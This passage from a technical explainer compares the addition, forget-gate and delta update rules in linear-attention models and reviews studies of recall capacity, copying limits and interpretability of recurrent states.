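For example, let the values be single numbers, so that the state is a row of two numbers. We first store the value 5 under the key $(1, 0)$ and then 10 under $(0.6, 0.8)$. With $\beta = 1$ and a gate of 0.5, the three rules give:

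| Rule | Final state | Reading for key 1 (should be 5) | Reading for key 2 (should be 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | (11, 8) | 11 | 13 |
| Forget gate | (8.5, 8) | 8.5 | 11.5 |
| Delta rule | (9.2, 5.6) | 9.2 | 10 |

Before the second write, the state already returns 3 for key 2, so the delta rule adds only 7. The state then returns the exact value for key 2, but the write still damages the older association. The gate reduces the cross-talk on key 2 by weakening the older association.

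The rules differ more when a key gets a new value. If we store 5 under key 1 and then replace it with 2, addition returns 7, the gate returns 4.5 and the delta rule returns 2. The gate also weakens every other entry, while the delta rule leaves entries with orthogonal keys unchanged.

Schlag and colleagues also tested language models that carried their state from one text segment to the next. Perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower is better) rose above 260 with plain addition, but was 29.4 with the delta rule. This fits the earlier argument that a recurrent state can't work on an endless sequence unless it removes old inputs.

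Later models combine the two mechanisms. According to *Dual DeltaNet* (2026), Gated DeltaNet adds a forget gate to the delta rule, Kimi Delta Attention gives each key dimension its own decay rate, and Gated DeltaNet-2 controls erasing and writing separately.

### Does a stored token change direction as it ages?

In the delayed-recall networks, the recurrent matrix changed the direction of each input's vector in the hidden state at every step. These update rules don't have to do that. Under plain addition, a stored pair's matrix $v_i k_i^\top$ never changes, as in the earlier case where $W_h$ is the identity. A forget gate shrinks the matrix as the pair ages but doesn't change its direction.

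The delta rule changes the direction, but the change depends on later inputs. In our example, the first write contributes $(5, 0)$ to the state. After the second write, its contribution is $(3.2, -2.4)$, because the rule has removed the part that lies along the second key. If the second key had been orthogonal to the first, the contribution would have stayed at $(5, 0)$. Only separate decay rates make the direction depend on age itself. For example, if the entries of a key $(1, 1)$ are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.5 at each step, the key turns from 45° to 29° after one step and to 17° after two.

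These models look up tokens by content, so they don't need a new direction for each age. Sequence length also affects memory differently than in the delayed-recall task, where the number of features grew with the delay. If the features are associations such as "key $a$ has value $b$", the vocabulary fixes how many there are, and a longer text increases how many are active at once. When order matters, a language model can include information about neighbouring tokens in the keys.

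### Copying and recall against state size

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) compares transformers with fixed-state models on copying. It proves that a model with a fixed-size state can't reliably copy random strings containing more bits than the state holds, which is the finite-precision limit again. A two-layer transformer can copy far longer strings by searching the original for the last few tokens it has written and outputting the token that followed them.

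Transformers of about 160 million parameters needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba models of similar size to learn to copy strings of up to 300 characters. In another task, the model had to find a short sequence in a longer text and output what came after it. The fixed-state models did poorly on texts longer than those in training when they were given the sequence after the text. They generalized perfectly when they were given it first, since they could ignore everything that didn't match. The comparison is useful because the two versions differ only in how much the model has to remember.

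Pretrained models showed a similar gap. Given a phone book of at least 70 entries, a Pythia transformer with 410 million parameters retrieved numbers more accurately than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion. But Jelassi and colleagues note that the larger Mamba models failed at copying even when their states had enough bits to hold the text, so the bit limit can't explain these failures.

Interference probably explains part of the difference. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, measured how many associations a trained state can hold. In their task, the model reads a list of random key–value pairs, drawn from 4,096 possible keys and 4,096 possible values, and must return the value when a key appears again. Models with a state of $m = 1{,}024$ numbers (four heads of 16 by 16) retrieved up to about 32 pairs. This limit grew in proportion to the state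 size, at about $m/32$, while changing the number of parameters from 0.27 to 4.4 million had little effect. Accuracy also declined gradually as pairs were added, as expected from interference.

In this task, 4,096 keys share 16 dimensions per head, so they must overlap heavily. This works because only a few of the keys occur in any one sequence. Schlag and colleagues' models needed only as many different keys as there were pairs, so they could give each key its own direction as long as there were no more keys than dimensions.

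The measured capacity is close to that of the random codes discussed earlier. If all keys and values have random entries of $\pm 1$ and we add the scores from all the heads, the signal-to-noise ratio for $T$ stored pairs is again $\sqrt{m/T}$. With 4,096 possible values, our earlier formula gives a capacity of about $m/49$ pairs at 99 percent accuracy and $m/40$ at 90 percent. These figures slightly underestimate the true capacity. The formula also predicts that quadrupling the vocabulary should reduce the capacity by 10 to 12 percent. In the experiment, the capacity fell by 11 percent, from $m/32$ to $m/36$.

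Other architectures show the same dependence:

- *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) found that the accuracy of gated linear attention rose with the size of the state, and that more pairs required a larger state. Softmax attention was almost perfect throughout.
- *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) found that recall in Mamba follows a normal curve with a threshold of about $\sqrt{2 \log V}$ for a vocabulary of size $V$. This is roughly the largest of $V$ random errors, so it is what one would expect if recall fails when a wrong token happens to outscore the correct one.

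Lindqvist and Orvieto found that a state of $m$ numbers could hold about $m/30$ tokens when the task was to copy random tokens. At that rate, 1,000 numbers would hold about 33 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues calculated that 1,000 numbers of 32 bits have room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. A state can therefore be full in practice while using only a small part of its bits.

The update rule affects capacity less than one might expect from *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024), which credits the delta rule with a better memory capacity than addition. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's small models, both rules retrieved about $m/32$ pairs. In a layer as large as those in their language models, DeltaNet (which uses the delta rule) retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs and plain linear attention retrieved 3,018. The two were almost equal at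 copying text overall, but DeltaNet copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, while the ratio for plain linear attention was 0.88. Neither task assigns a new value to an existing key, so the delta rule can't benefit from its ability to overwrite.

### Failures with room to spare

One layer can recall thousands of pairs, yet pretrained models with many layers fail on much less. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave a pretrained DeltaNet a passage of 4,096 tokens followed by the same passage again. During the repetition, it predicted about 50 percent of the tokens correctly, about the same as without the first copy. After they fine-tuned it on copying, it predicted 99.8 percent correctly. Fine-tuning didn't change the size of the state, so a lack of capacity can't have caused the original failure.

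A likely reason is that recall rarely helps a model predict ordinary text. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained models with about 340 million parameters and measured the loss on tokens that complete a rare pair of tokens from earlier in the same text. On these tokens, the loss of the fixed-state models was 0.12 to 0.22 higher than that of softmax attention, while on all other tokens the losses differed by at most 0.04. Only 1.7 percent of tokens completed such a pair, so better recall would reduce the total training loss very little.

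Repeating sentences within the training texts and giving more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context improved recall without a larger state. Using both methods for the last 20 percent of training closed the gap with a normally trained transformer on rare pairs repeated over long distances, though general language modelling became slightly worse.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, found an even clearer case in very small networks. Networks that could recall 32 pairs fell to chance when they had to recall one of only four pairs after distracting tokens. This happened with several update rules, even at the shortest length tested. But when they varied the distance between the pairs and the question during training, the same architecture's accuracy rose from 0.021 to 1.000. Seven of ten training runs succeeded with this curriculum,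 and one of ten without it. At longer distances, the simple version of the curriculum failed, and they had to increase the distance in stages. These are preliminary results from synthetic tasks, but they show that a network can fail at recall even when it has far more capacity than it needs.

Parts of the model outside the recurrent state also affect recall. Many recurrent language models include a short convolution, which mixes each token's key, query and value with those of the previous few tokens. In Boesch and Wee's experiments, adding one raised a gated delta-rule network's accuracy on 32 pairs from 0.52 to 0.98 without enlarging the recurrent state. The convolution probably helps because the layer must store a value under the key that came one token earlier, which requires information about both tokens at once. Part of the advantage came from easier training, since the network without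 the convolution reached 0.87 with a better learning rate. When whole architectures are compared, poor recall can therefore result from a missing convolution rather than a weak memory.

Hybrid models avoid the problem by combining recurrent layers with some softmax attention. *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) cites evidence that one full-attention layer for every three to six linear ones is enough to match a transformer's recall. The recurrent layers may then have little need to store distant tokens, which would make hybrids a poor place to look for temporal superposition.

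### What researchers have found inside the models

Recall experiments support the general claim that associations interfere in a fixed-size state, but they don't show how a trained language model arranges past tokens. To find temporal superposition as Sharma and colleagues define it, one would have to place the same feature at different distances before the current token in many texts, estimate its direction in the recurrent state at each distance, and show that these directions differ, overlap and can still be read. One could then replace the vector for one distance with the vector for another and check whether the model behaves as if the feature had occurred at the other distance. No published study of a trained language model seems to have done this, though the question is recent and such a study could be easy to miss.

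Several studies come close:

- *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) gave an LSTM language model the same text after different beginnings and measured how long the difference persisted in each unit. This shows how long units retain context, but not whether it changes direction.
- *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that after a feature becomes active, some of its signal remains along the same direction in the hidden states of later tokens. A feature that moved to a new direction would look as if it had faded.
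- *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to compare a small Mamba model with a small Pythia transformer and describes Mamba's superposition as highly structured. But it studied the vectors that pass between layers, which can reveal spatial superposition, and the two dictionaries had different sizes.

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) is the most direct study of the recurrent state. It uses a sparse autoencoder whose dictionary entries are outer products, like the updates that Gated DeltaNet writes into its state. Young trained the autoencoder on the small hybrid model Qwen3.5-0.8B. At positions where an entry was active, Young replaced the model's own update with that entry and let the model continue. At 92.4 percent of 4,851 positions, the output was closer to the original than when the update was deleted.

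The same test succeeded at 88.1 percent of positions in a Mamba-2 model, but at only 48 percent, about chance, in the larger Qwen3.5-4B. Autoencoders trained with different random seeds shared fewer than 1 percent of their entries. The entries can therefore substitute for single updates in some models, but they are not a reliable list of the features in the state.

Young derived a formula that bears indirectly on age. It gives how much a small addition to the state at step $t_0$ changes the score of a token at a later step $t$. The formula multiplies three numbers: how well the addition matches the later query, how well it matches the output vector for that token, and the product of all the forget gates between $t_0$ and $t$. Age affects the result only through the gates, so the formula treats the addition as shrinking without changing direction.

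For eight dictionary entries in one head, the formula predicted the measured changes with a median $R^2$ of 0.98. So these entries seem to fade without changing direction, unlike the vectors in the delayed-recall networks. But Young notes that the formula works best when an entry is nearly orthogonal to later keys, which is also when the delta rule barely changes the entry's direction. The formula failed in the heads he tested in Mamba-2 and Qwen3.5-4B, where the $R^2$ was slightly negative.
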